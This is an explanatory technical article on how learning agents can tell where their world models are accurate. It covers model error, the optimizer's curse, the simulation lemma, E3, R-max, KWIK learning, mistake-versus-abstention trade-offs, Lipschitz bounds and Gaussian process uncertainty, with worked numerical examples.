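# Where a world model can be trusted: the boundary of its accuracy and safe learning

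## What it means for a model to be accurate in one region and wrong in another

A world model, whether learned from data or written by hand, predicts what will follow from an action in a given situation. Robots, automated vehicles and game-playing programs use such models to compare actions before taking any of them. Every model is based on limited experience or simplifying assumptions, so one that predicts well in familiar situations can be badly wrong in others. A system that acts on the predictions therefore needs some way to tell where they are accurate. Writers on safety assurance and oversight now ask for this explicitly. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that justified confidence in a system depends on operating limits and bounds on uncertainty, which prediction alone does not supply. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the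 Validity of the Learned Environment* says that anyone deploying a model should be able to identify, among other things, the point at which it stops being reliable.

### States, actions and model error

Most of the technical work uses a mathematical framework called the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), which depends only on s and a. The agent collects a reward at each step, discounted by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the average discounted sum of rewards it earns. The agent has no access to p, so it uses a model p̂, usually fitted to a record of past transitions. It also has a planner, which is any procedure that tries actions in the model and returns those with the best predicted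 results.

*Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models* (LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer, 2024) illustrates the problem with a toy example. A robot moves about a grid, and its model predicts that each move takes it to the intended cell. Some cells are icy, and a robot that moves left or right over one of them slides two cells backwards. The model is therefore perfect on dry, open floor but off by three cells when the robot slides on ice.

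Model error is the distance between what the model predicts for a state and action and what actually happens. If the outcome is certain, we can use an ordinary distance between the predicted and actual next states. Random outcomes require comparing two probability distributions, usually by total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that p and p̂ assign to any one event. If a move succeeds 90% of the time and the model predicts success with certainty, the error is 0.1.

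For a tolerance κ, the truly accurate region contains every state and action whose model error is at most κ. Nobody can compute this region without p, and an agent that had p would not need a model. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) call estimating this set intractable and replace it with the set of states where separately trained neural networks disagree about the next state by less than a threshold. LaGrassa and colleagues train a second predictor to estimate the model's error, and they admit a transition if that estimate plus two standard deviations stays below the tolerance. Either method yields a trusted region, the set of states and actions that pass the agent's own test. The definitions don't guarantee that this region matches the truly accurate one. Disagreement among networks is also a different quantity from error, though the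 2024 paper writes κ for the limit on both.

### False acceptance and false rejection

The trusted region can include places where the model is wrong (false acceptance) or leave out places where it is right (false rejection). LaGrassa and colleagues score their robots on both errors but give more weight to avoiding false acceptance, because the trusted region only has to be large enough to contain one workable plan. A robot can take another route if it wrongly avoids a dry corridor, but it fails if it wrongly trusts its model in an icy one.

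If trusting the model brings a benefit B when it is right and a loss L when it is wrong, trusting it does more good than harm on average only when the probability of it being wrong is below B/(B + L). This threshold is one half when the loss equals the benefit, and one in a thousand when the loss is 999 times the benefit.

Irreversible harm also matters in a way that the size of L does not capture. An agent can correct a false rejection later, after collecting more data, but it cannot learn from a false acceptance that destroys the robot. The risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin at each decision has only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand decisions.

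False rejection has its own price all the same. An agent that rejects every route to its goal achieves nothing, and if it never enters a region it has wrongly rejected, it may never collect the data that would correct the mistake. (Accuracy is also a different matter from safety, since a model can predict a fall off a cliff perfectly.)

### Uncertainty from missing data and from chance

A prediction can be uncertain because the model lacks data (epistemic uncertainty) or because the world itself is random (aleatoric uncertainty). Only epistemic uncertainty can be reduced with more data, and only it bears on where to trust a model. A model that gives a fair coin even odds has no error, for example, even though nobody can predict the toss.

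Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the agent measures and which models it considers. In the survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn against treating the distinction as absolute, because a change of context can turn one kind into the other. LaGrassa and colleagues encountered an example when they had a real robot water a plant. The robot's description of the scene recorded the position of the plant's container but not how the branches hung, so the branches' effect on the water appeared in the data as noise. A robot that tracked the branches could have learned part of that effect.

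Collecting more data from the region where a model is already accurate can fail to extend that region, and the agent then needs data from outside it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes a world with two regions. All the training data come from region 0, where outcomes are fair coin flips. In region 1, a fixed hidden bit determines the outcome. An agent that has to predict region 1 faces one full bit of uncertainty, all of it epistemic. A billion more observations from region 0 would not reduce that uncertainty, but a single observation from region 1 would eliminate it. If a small fraction η of the data does come from region 1, the agent needs on the order of 1/η samples before its uncertainty falls appreciably.

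A model may also be wrong with no sign of uncertainty. The grid robot's model cannot represent ice, and refitting it to any number of slides would not change that. *Position* (2025) explains that researchers classify such errors differently. Some count them as aleatoric because no data can reduce them within the chosen family of models, while others do not because a better family would reduce them. For an agent, the classification matters less than the consequence that low epistemic uncertainty implies low model error only if the family of models can represent the world. Frauenknecht and colleagues state that assumption openly when they use disagreement as a stand-in for error.

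### Why a planner finds the errors

A forecaster who encounters situations at random can tolerate a model that is occasionally wrong. Such errors are a bigger problem for a planner, because it searches for the action with the highest predicted value, and that value may be high because the model overestimates it.

In a simple example, a planner chooses among 100 actions, each with a true value of 0. The model's estimate of each value has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution, so every estimate is unbiased. The planner picks the action with the highest estimate. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected largest of n such draws as (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which is about 2.5 for n = 100. The chosen action therefore has a predicted value of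 about 2.5, on average, and a true value of 0.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed this effect for business decisions. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures, an average disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations with three equally good options and 1.54 with ten, and a short proof that does not assume a normal distribution. The proof compares the option the planner chose with the truly best option. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much. Since this excess averages zero for the best option, it must average zero or more for the chosen one.

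The effect grows slowly with the number of options (a million independent ones give about 4.9). It shrinks when the true values are far apart or the errors are correlated. Similar actions in a learned model often share their errors, so 100 of them may behave like far fewer independent options.

Real errors differ in size and are often larger outside the boundary, so the curse tends to lead a planner that ignores the boundary to choose actions beyond it. In a modified version of the example, 90 of the actions lie in a well-explored region, where the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and ten lie outside it, where the standard deviation is 1. The highest estimate among the 90 averages about 0.25, and the highest among the ten about 1.5. The planner chooses one of the ten more than 99 times in 100, although they make up a tenth of the options and are no better than the rest.

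*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how planners that adjust a sequence of actions step by step to improve its predicted result push the model into states that the training data rarely or never contained. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, longer optimization ended in a plan that failed on 14% to 68% of the problems an earlier plan had solved. The effect is not uniform. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner overestimated its return by about 2 when it looked ten steps ahead, but part of that was expected from the way the value estimate was fitted. The experiments also gave no evidence that adding gradient-based optimization to a sampling planner made it exploit the model more. *Latent Energy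 Action Planning with World Models* (2026) claims that optimization concentrates on plans for which the model's error happens to be favourable, but that these plans need not all leave the training data behind.

### How small errors add up

The examples so far concern a single choice. To plan further ahead, an agent feeds the model its own predictions. The simulation lemma, a standard result that goes back to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on exploration, bounds the resulting error in value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent knows them exactly, and the model's one-step error is at most ε everywhere in total variation distance, then any policy's value in the model differs from its value in the world by at most γε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor.

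With γ = 0.99, no policy's return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Even an error as small as ε = 0.001 allows a gap of 9.9, nearly a tenth of that maximum.

The horizon is squared because it affects both the chance of an error and its size. At each step, the predicted and actual courses of events diverge with probability at most ε. A discount of 0.99 makes about 100 steps matter, so there are about 100 chances to diverge. Once they diverge, the predicted future reward can be wrong by up to 100 units. With ε = 0.001, the total error is at most about 0.001 × 100 × 100 = 10.

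The lemma's constant varies between sources, so it helps to check which distance a source uses. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use twice the total variation, which puts an extra 2 in the denominator, so an error of 0.001 on their scale allows a value gap of 4.95. The version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) has a looser constant and would allow 19.8. Lobel and Parr also derive the best possible bound. In the example it is 9.0 where the lemma gives 9.9, and at an error of 0.01 it is 49.7 where the lemma gives 99, which is too large to be useful. They show that the bound cannot be tightened further by giving a case that reaches it, in which the real state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model includes a small chance at each step of dropping into a state with no reward. If the world has that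 chance of dropping and the model lacks it, the model overestimates the value by the same gap.

When an agent chooses its policy using the model, that policy can fall short of the best one by twice the gap between predicted and true value, because the model may underestimate the best policy's value and overestimate the chosen one's. This is the worst case, and the typical loss may be far smaller. But a planner searches for policies with high predicted values, so it is more likely than a random choice to pick one whose value the model greatly overestimates.

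The lemma as first stated requires accuracy everywhere, which no learned model has. The version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* averages the error over only the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model, so a model can be very inaccurate on ice if the plan never touches ice. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove a similar bound for imagined trajectories that stop on leaving a chosen region, so only the worst error inside the region counts. This is the mathematical reason for drawing a boundary. The error tolerance must also be chosen with the acceptable value gap in mind, since keeping the gap below 1 in the example requires a one-step error of about 0.0001.

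### Gradual errors and yes-or-no decisions

Most model errors have no sharp boundary like the edge of the ice, which separates where the model is plainly right from where it is plainly wrong. Frauenknecht and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated pendulum whose recorded motions trace a spiral through the space of possible states. The model's error is low near the spiral and rises with distance from it. Drawing a line between "accurate" and "inaccurate" regions requires someone to choose an error tolerance, and a slightly different tolerance would move the line.

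The agent either takes an action or doesn't, so it must apply a cutoff to a continuous estimate of error. Two situations with nearly equal errors can fall on opposite sides of that cutoff, which is tolerable if the cutoff leaves a margin and dangerous if the error rises steeply just beyond it. More data can sharpen the estimate of where the trusted region ends. In the plant-watering trials of LaGrassa and colleagues, the region grew and its edge became more precise with more trajectories, but the error still varied from place to place.

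A boundary is clear enough to be useful only if the agent can compute it before acting, from data it already has. The size of the error it tolerates must depend on the consequences of error over the relevant horizon. The boundary also needs a limit on false acceptance that holds when the planner searches many transitions, which a good average score does not guarantee. If a test wrongly passes 2% of inaccurate transitions, a search that examines 1,000 of them will find about 20 that pass, and any one of these can mislead the planner if it looks attractive.

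Uncertainty needs a limit over the whole plan as well as at each step. If each step of a 20-step plan independently has a 98% chance of being within tolerance, the chance that all 20 are is about two in three. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets two thresholds. An imagined trajectory ends when it reaches a state and action where the model is too uncertain. It also ends when the accumulated uncertainty grows too large, even if every step has been inside the trusted region.

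## Sharp boundaries: dividing situations into known and unknown

A sharp boundary is easiest to draw in a world with a limited number of separate states and actions. The agent keeps a record for each state-action pair, counts how often it has tried the pair, and treats the pair as known once the count reaches some number m. Until then, it treats the pair as unknown, whatever it has recorded. On the icy grid, this agent would learn the ice cell by cell, because its record of a move from an icy cell would include the slide after m tries.

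### E3: explore or exploit

In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) used this division to prove that an agent can learn to act almost as well as possible in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of states, the planning horizon and the accuracy required. They named their algorithm E3, for Explicit Explore or Exploit.

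E3 classifies each state as known or unknown. A state becomes known once the agent has tried every action there often enough. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least there. It takes at most m such steps in each state, so in a world with N states it takes at most N × m before every state is known.

When the agent arrives in a known state, it plans T steps ahead in a partial model. This model contains only the known states, plus one extra state that stands for everything else. Any transition that would leave the known states leads to the extra state, and the agent never gets out of it again. The agent then makes two calculations:

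- To exploit, it gives the extra state a reward of zero and looks for the policy with the highest return. Real rewards are never negative in this setting, so the policy will earn at least roughly what the model predicts, wherever it ends up.
- To explore, it gives the extra state the maximum reward and every known state zero. The best policy is now one that leaves the known states quickly.

One of the two must succeed. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent's goal is an average reward within 0.05 of the best possible over T steps. Take the best policy in the real world and divide the runs it can produce into those that stay among the known states and those that leave. If the runs that stay contribute all but 0.05 of the policy's average reward, the agent can use the partial model to find a policy nearly as good. Otherwise the runs that leave contribute more than 0.05. No run can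 average more than 1, so the runs that leave must have a total probability above 0.05, and the agent can find a policy that leaves the known states at least that often. Kearns and Singh call this the Explore or Exploit Lemma. The simulation lemma bounds the effect of the model's small remaining errors in the known states.

The agent has to plan its exploration, because random attempts can take far too long. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* describes a world that works like a combination lock. The reward lies at the end of a chain of states, and in each state every action but one sends the agent back to the start. With two actions and a chain of 20 states, an agent acting at random reaches the reward about once in a million tries. E3 works through the chain one state at a time, because it can plan a route through the states it knows to the first one it doesn't.

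### R-max: one optimistic model

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) replaced the two calculations with one. Its agent starts with a model in which every action in every state gives the maximum reward, Rmax, and leads to a fictitious state that gives Rmax forever. The agent computes the best T-step policy in this model, follows it, and records where each action leads. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it marks that state-action pair as known, replaces the fictitious transition with the observed frequencies, and plans again.

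The agent never decides whether to explore or exploit. It always follows the policy that looks best, and unknown pairs look very good. The proof that this works compares the return the policy has in the optimistic model with the return it earns in the world:

1. The optimistic model never pays less than the world does, so the best return in the model is at least as high as the best return in the world.
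2. Along any course of events that avoids unknown pairs, the model and the world pay the same.
3. The policy's real return can therefore fall short of its predicted return by at most Rmax times the probability of reaching an unknown pair.

If the probability of visiting an unknown pair during a block of T steps is below α/Rmax, the agent's real return is within α of the best possible. Otherwise, the agent has at least an α/Rmax chance of visiting an unknown pair and adding to its record.

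With ten states, two actions and m = 100, the agent can make at most 2,000 visits to unknown state-action pairs. If Rmax is 1 and α is 0.1, each block that falls short has at least a 10% chance of including one of those visits, so the expected number of such blocks is at most 20,000, however long the agent runs.

But the guarantee requires m to be much larger than 100. Brafman and Tennenholtz set it at (4NT·Rmax/ε)³ or more, where ε is the permitted error in the average reward. For ten states, ten planning steps, rewards up to 1 and an error of 0.1, that is at least 64 billion visits to each pair. They wrote that they had little intuition about how the algorithm would perform in practice. With a practical value of m, R-max still follows the logic of the argument, but the guarantee no longer applies.

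### Why a sharp boundary is not a safety rule

Both algorithms track exactly where their trusted region ends, and both use that boundary to explore beyond it. Suppose a robot running R-max explores a plateau with a cliff. It has never stepped over the edge, so its model predicts that doing so will earn the highest possible reward forever, and the robot heads for the edge. It would have to fall m times before its model stopped predicting that reward.

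The theorems don't rule this out, because an agent can meet their standard even after a disaster. Brafman and Tennenholtz define a policy's value as its long-run average reward from the worst starting state. If the world contains a pit where no policy earns anything, every policy has a value of zero by this definition, and an agent at the bottom of the pit satisfies the guarantee. Brafman and Tennenholtz defend the definition with an example in which one action is right and any other leads to a state of very low value. They argue that a learner without prior knowledge can't be expected to guess the right action, and can learn it only if it can return to the original state and try the alternatives. They add that their results are mainly interesting in worlds where every state can be reached from every other.

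Kearns and Singh face the same difficulty. When they measure return as an average over a long life, an agent can make up for what they call its "youthful mistakes". With discounted rewards it can't recover early losses, so they require only that it end up with a policy that is nearly optimal from the state it has reached. E3 also needs to know the best achievable return to tell when exploitation is good enough. Their simplest way to remove that requirement is to have the agent explore every state it can reach in reasonable time before exploiting. For practical use, they suggest making exploration less likely over time, but the agent still sets out for unknown states with no check on what it might find there.

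The optimism causes this problem, not the boundary. The same division could keep an agent in known situations if unknown pairs gave the minimum reward instead of the maximum, as they do in E3's exploitation step. But an agent that always planned that way might never correct the mistake of treating a pair as unknown when its model is accurate there.

### Knowing what it knows

Counting also makes poor use of experience, because a visit to one state gives no information about any other. Langford and co-authors addressed this with metric-E3, an algorithm that assumes a measure of distance between states and builds accurate local models from nearby experience. The time it needs depends on the number of neighbourhoods required to cover the space. A one-metre track has a thousand positions if they are recorded to the nearest millimetre, but ten neighbourhoods of ten centimetres cover it.

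Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, asked what any learner must do to fill the role of counting in R-max. In their framework, usually shortened to KWIK, the learner has a set of hypotheses H, a tolerance ε and a permitted failure probability δ. The environment picks the true hypothesis from H and then presents one input after another. For each input, the learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know". A single prediction that is off by more than ε makes the whole run a failure. If the learner answers "I don't know", it observes the output, possibly with noise. The chance of a failed run must not exceed δ, and the number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a bound that depends on ε, δ and the size of the problem.

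The inputs for which the learner makes predictions form its trusted region. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner makes no false acceptances during the whole run. This holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs, so it also holds when a planner searches for the inputs where errors would look most attractive. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) reports that an agent that plans with a learned model is efficient if the model's learner is efficient in the KWIK sense.

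Li and colleagues introduce the idea with a small navigation problem. An agent repeatedly travels from a start to a goal by one of three routes. Every edge has a vector of three features, and its cost is a weighted sum of those features. The agent knows the features but not the weights, which are fixed at [1, 2, 0]. Each route includes four edges with features [1, 1, 1], which cost 3 each, and the routes differ in their remaining edges.

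| Route | Remaining edges | True cost | Cost by regression after one trip | Cost by algebra after one trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] twice | 12 | 14 | undetermined |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 | 14 |

(The paper gives the bottom route a cost of 15 in one place and 14 in another, but 14 is what the vectors imply.)

The agent first takes the middle route, which has the fewest edges, and learns that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. An ordinary regression can fit these observations perfectly with weights of [1, 1, 1], which give estimated costs of 14, 13 and 14 for the three routes. The agent therefore takes the middle route again. Every edge it crosses costs what the model predicted, so it has no reason to change and keeps taking this route forever, at a cost of 13 each time.

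The KWIK learner instead works out which costs the observations determine. The first weight must be 1 and the other two must add up to 2, but the observations don't determine how that 2 is split. An edge with features [0, 1, 1] costs 2 under any split, so the bottom route must cost 14, although the agent has never taken it. The cost of [0, 0, 1] is the third weight alone, which is still unknown. The learner therefore outputs "I don't know", and the agent provisionally assumes a cost of zero and tries the top route. It finds that the edge does cost zero, which determines all the weights and confirms that the top route costs 12. If the third weight had been 2, the top route would have cost 16, and the agent would have taken a suboptimal route once before returning to the middle one. With d features, an agent that reasons this way takes a suboptimal route at most d times.

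### When a learner may answer

That example uses linear algebra, but the same rule applies to any finite set of hypotheses when observations are free of noise. The enumeration algorithm keeps every hypothesis that fits the observations. If all the remaining hypotheses give the same output for a new input, it returns that output. If they disagree, it refuses to predict, observes the answer, and discards the hypotheses that predicted it incorrectly. Each refusal eliminates at least one hypothesis but never the true one, so the algorithm refuses at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of hypotheses.

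Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. One regular, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two are. Ten regulars can form 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who memorized the outcome for each might have to refuse to predict 1,024 times. But only 90 pairs of instigator and peacemaker are possible, so enumeration needs at most 89 refusals.

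The rule resembles the network-disagreement test of Frauenknecht and colleagues, except that enumeration checks every hypothesis that fits the data. A handful of networks is only a small sample of those hypotheses, so the networks can all make the same prediction while a hypothesis outside the sample makes a different one.

A trusted region drawn in this way need not surround the data. In another of the paper's examples, the learner has to predict the distance from each input point on a plane to a hidden point. Two observations usually leave two candidates for the hidden point, which are mirror images across the line through the two inputs. Every point on that line is equally far from both candidates, so the learner can predict the distance exactly anywhere on the line, however far from its data. The candidates give different distances for any point off the line, so the learner must decline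 to predict there, even close to an earlier input. A third observation off the line shows which candidate is correct.

Noise changes the reasoning, since a single observation can no longer eliminate a hypothesis. The simplest case is a biased coin whose probability of heads the learner has to estimate. By a standard inequality, it is enough to refuse for

(1 / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

tosses and then give the observed frequency. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, this gives 50 × ln 40, or 185 tosses. A tolerance of 0.01 takes 18,445. The discounted example in the previous section called for a one-step error of about 0.0001, and at that tolerance the formula asks for some 184 million tosses of one coin.

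R-max fits the framework because its model learner can treat each probability of moving from one state to another under a given action as a separate coin, and predict it after enough tosses. Ten states and two actions give 200 such probabilities. To keep the overall failure probability at 0.05, the learner can allow each one a failure probability of 0.05/200, which raises the requirement from 185 tosses to 450. One visit to a state-action pair counts as a toss for all ten of its possible next states, so the 20 pairs need 9,000 visits in total. This total depends mainly on the number of pairs, while requiring all 200 estimates to be accurate at once only slightly more than doubles the visits each pair needs.

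### The price of never being wrong

A learner that must never be wrong may have to refuse very often. In the navigation problem without noise, d refusals are enough for d features. When the observed costs are noisy, the best bound that Li and colleagues report for linear functions is of order d³/ε⁴, where ε is the tolerance, leaving out logarithmic factors. For three features and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 270,000 refusals, compared with 3 without noise. This is an upper bound for one algorithm, so a better method might need fewer.

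For some problems, a KWIK learner cannot avoid a large number of refusals. One example is learning a conjunction, a rule under which an outcome occurs only when every condition on an unknown list is met. Suppose the list is drawn from n yes-or-no variables. A learner that is allowed to guess can answer "no" whenever it is uncertain and will make at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) refusals. For 40 variables, that means at most 41 mistakes, compared with roughly a million refusals.

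*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) gives an even starker case, in which exactly one of 2^n inputs is positive and the rest are negative. The learner that guesses answers "negative" every time until it makes its one mistake. The KWIK learner has to refuse on every input it hasn't seen, because any of them might be positive. With n = 20, it may refuse 1,048,575 times.

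Both bounds treat all mistakes as equal, which makes guessing look clearly better here. But if the positive input is the one situation in a million that destroys the machine, the guessing learner's only mistake is to call that situation harmless. The bounds can't determine whether avoiding that mistake justifies a million refusals, or whether the agent needs some other source of information about the danger.

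### Realizability

The KWIK guarantee of accuracy depends on realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers. If it isn't, the learner must still stay within the limit on refusals, but its predictions may be wrong by any amount. In the navigation problem, the learner calculates that the [0, 1, 1] edge costs 2 because it assumes that costs are a weighted sum of features. If the edge had a toll that the features didn't record and really cost 20, the learner would still calculate 2 with the same certainty.

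The learner may also be unable to detect its errors. In the KWIK protocol, it observes the output only when it declines to predict, so it doesn't see the correct output after a confident but wrong prediction. The enumeration algorithm can discover that its assumption is false if its observations eliminate every hypothesis, but it observes outputs only for inputs on which the remaining hypotheses disagree.

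Counting visits also relies on this assumption. Brafman and Tennenholtz require that the agent always recognize which state it is in and that the transition probabilities in each state stay fixed. If a robot identifies a grid cell by position alone and the cell freezes only at night, the robot will mark the cell as known after m daytime visits, even though it has never visited the cell while it was frozen.

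One protection is to consider more hypotheses, though this leads to more refusals. Li and colleagues show how to combine learners for different families of functions. In their example, the output is either the distance from a hidden point on a line or a straight-line function of the input. After seeing an output of 2 for input 2 and an output of 4 for input 8, the distance learner places the hidden point at 4 and predicts 3 for input 1, while the straight-line learner predicts 5/3. Because they disagree, the combined learner refuses to predict, and the true output of 3 then rules out the straight line. Each family alone needs two refusals, and the combination needs three. This helps only if one of the families is right. Li and colleagues left learning without realizability as an open problem, which the 2011 paper on agnostic KWIK learning took up. In learning theory, "agnostic" methods don't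 assume the truth is among the hypotheses.

### Trading mistakes for refusals

Where mistakes are survivable, allowing a learner even one can prevent a great many refusals to predict. Sayedi and colleagues analysed a learner that may make up to k mistakes. Their protocol, unlike KWIK, reveals the true answer after every round, even when the learner has made a prediction.

With one permitted mistake, the learner keeps the surviving hypotheses as before and compares their answers to a yes-or-no question. If fewer than √|H| of them are in the minority, it gives the majority answer, and otherwise it refuses. Each refusal eliminates at least √|H| hypotheses, so there can be at most √|H| refusals before the mistake. After the mistake, only the minority survives, which is fewer than √|H| hypotheses. The learner then switches to plain enumeration, which needs at most √|H| more refusals.

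In general, a learner allowed k mistakes needs at most (k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k+1)) refusals, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. For a million hypotheses, the bound is 999,999 refusals with no mistakes (by enumeration), 2,000 with one, 300 with two and 60 with five. A learner allowed twenty mistakes never needs to refuse, because it can always follow the majority of the remaining hypotheses, and each mistake then eliminates at least half of them.

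Sayedi and colleagues relate this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with one egg has to try every floor in order from the bottom. A second egg lets them skip floors until the first one breaks, then go up one floor at a time from the last safe floor, which takes about √(2n) drops in a building of n floors. Being allowed a mistake helps a learner as much as a spare egg helps in the puzzle, and a robot that would not survive its first mistake is in the same position as someone with one egg.

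The voting method has to keep track of every hypothesis, which is impossible when there are exponentially many, so Sayedi and colleagues also designed faster methods for particular problems. One is for a machine that fails whenever at least one harmful switch is on, where the learner doesn't know in advance which switches are harmful. The learner sorts the switches into harmful, harmless and undecided. If a harmful switch is on, it predicts failure, and if only harmless ones are on, it predicts no failure. If exactly one undecided switch is on and no harmful one is, it refuses to predict, and the true outcome shows whether that switch is harmful. If two or more undecided switches are on and no harmful one is, it predicts failure. If the machine doesn't fail, all of those switches must be harmless, so the learner classifies at least two switches with every mistake. With n switches, it therefore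 makes at most n/2 mistakes, where a standard learner might make n. If it makes M mistakes, it refuses at most n − 2M times.

This learner can only make false alarms. It never predicts that the machine will run when it will fail, so it can make ten mistakes without damaging anything. The learner that always guesses "negative" until it meets the one positive input makes only one mistake, but that mistake is a missed danger. When some errors are much worse than others, the kind of mistake a learner can make matters more than the number.

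A refusal can also carry a penalty and yield no information. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that incurs a fixed penalty c for abstaining, usually smaller than the penalty for a mistake, and never learns the true answer in rounds when it abstains. The paper's examples include a doctor who can order more tests instead of making a diagnosis, and a self-driving car that can hand control back to the driver. The learner chooses among K rules, each of which specifies how to predict and when to abstain. Its performance is measured by regret, the difference between its total penalty and that of the best single rule in hindsight.

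For one of their algorithms, the expected regret after T rounds with K rules and an abstention cost of c is at most √(2(c² + 1) T ln K), even if an adversary chooses the inputs and answers. With 100 rules, an abstention cost of 0.2 and 10,000 rounds, this comes to about 310, or 0.03 per round. The bound doesn't require realizability, meaning that one of the rules is correct. Unlike KWIK, however, it doesn't guarantee that each individual prediction is accurate. If the best available rule is often wrong, the learner may be wrong about as often.

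For an agent that acts in the world, it matters whether a refusal brings an observation. In the KWIK protocol it always does, and R-max obtains that observation by trying the unknown action. An agent that refuses by staying away gets no observation, which is the situation Cortes and colleagues describe. It needs other evidence to move the boundary without taking the risk, such as a person demonstrating the action or similar situations that it can enter safely.

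## Fuzzy boundaries: estimating the model's error at each point

An agent in a continuous world almost never returns to exactly the same state, so it can't measure the model's error at each state through repeated visits. It has to estimate the error in new situations from the errors it has measured in others, which only works if similar situations behave alike. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) consider safe learning impossible in general without some such assumption, because even a slight change of policy in a discontinuous system can lead to drastically different behaviour.

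The common estimators of a model's error are Lipschitz bounds, Gaussian processes, ensembles of neural networks and conformal prediction. They differ mainly in how much they assume about smoothness and how strong a guarantee they give in return.

### Bounds from a maximum rate of change

A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, apply this idea to the error of a learned model. If the error at a training point is e, the error at a distance d from that point is at most

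e + L × d

The inputs are the training points, the errors measured there and the constant L. The output is an upper limit on the error that rises steadily with distance from the training points. If L is correct, the limit is certain to hold at every point.

With a training error of 0.05, an L of 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.15, the agent can trust its model up to a distance of 0.5 from the training point. If L is 0.4, it can trust the model only up to 0.25.

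Knuth and colleagues also compute a single limit on the model's error for a whole region. In their one-dimensional example, L is 0.1919, the largest training error is 0.1161, and no point is more than 0.3633 from a training point. The error is therefore at most 0.1859 anywhere in the region. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) lets the limit vary from point to point, so it is tighter near data the model fits well.

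The agent needs dense data to get a small limit on the model's error everywhere. At a spacing of 0.1, covering a six-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes about a million points, compared with ten for a line of length 1.

The agent also has to estimate L. Knuth and colleagues sample many pairs of points and calculate the slope of the error between the points in each pair. They record the steepest slope in each batch, fit a distribution with a finite upper limit to these maxima, and use the upper end of a confidence interval for that limit as L. This overestimates the true constant with a chosen probability ρ, but strictly only as the batches become infinitely large. A higher ρ gives a larger L and therefore a smaller trusted region. Their planner uses three such constants, so its overall guarantee holds with probability ρ³, which is about 86% if ρ is 95%.

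The method requires a deterministic world, because if the same action in the same state can have two outcomes, the slope between them is infinite. The samples must also cover the places where the outcome changes steeply. If no pair of points spans the edge of an icy patch, for example, the estimate of L may be far too low there.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as a random draw from a family of functions. Its kernel, k(x, x′), specifies how strongly the values at two inputs x and x′ vary together. Given some observations, the method returns a mean μ(x) as the prediction and a standard deviation σ(x) as the error estimate.

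For noise-free observations, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) gives the variance as

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ Kₙ⁻¹ kₙ(x)

where Kₙ contains the kernel values between the n observed inputs and kₙ(x) the values between those inputs and x. The first term is the variance before any data, and the second is the part that the data explain.

A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be before their values become nearly unrelated. With a single observation at 0, the standard deviation is

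σ(x) = √(1 − exp(−x²/ℓ²))

If ℓ is 1, the standard deviation is 0 at the observation, 0.47 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.80 at a distance of 1. At a distance of 2 it is 0.99, almost its value of 1 before any observation. An agent that trusts its model wherever the standard deviation is at most 0.5 will trust it out to a distance of about 0.54.

If the agent assumes a length scale of 2, the same cut-off lets it trust the model out to 1.07, which doubles the width of the trusted region without any new data. If the correct length scale is 1, the standard deviation at the new edge is 0.83. The boundary depends on both the data and the smoothness assumption, and the agent cannot tell from a single observation which length scale is right.

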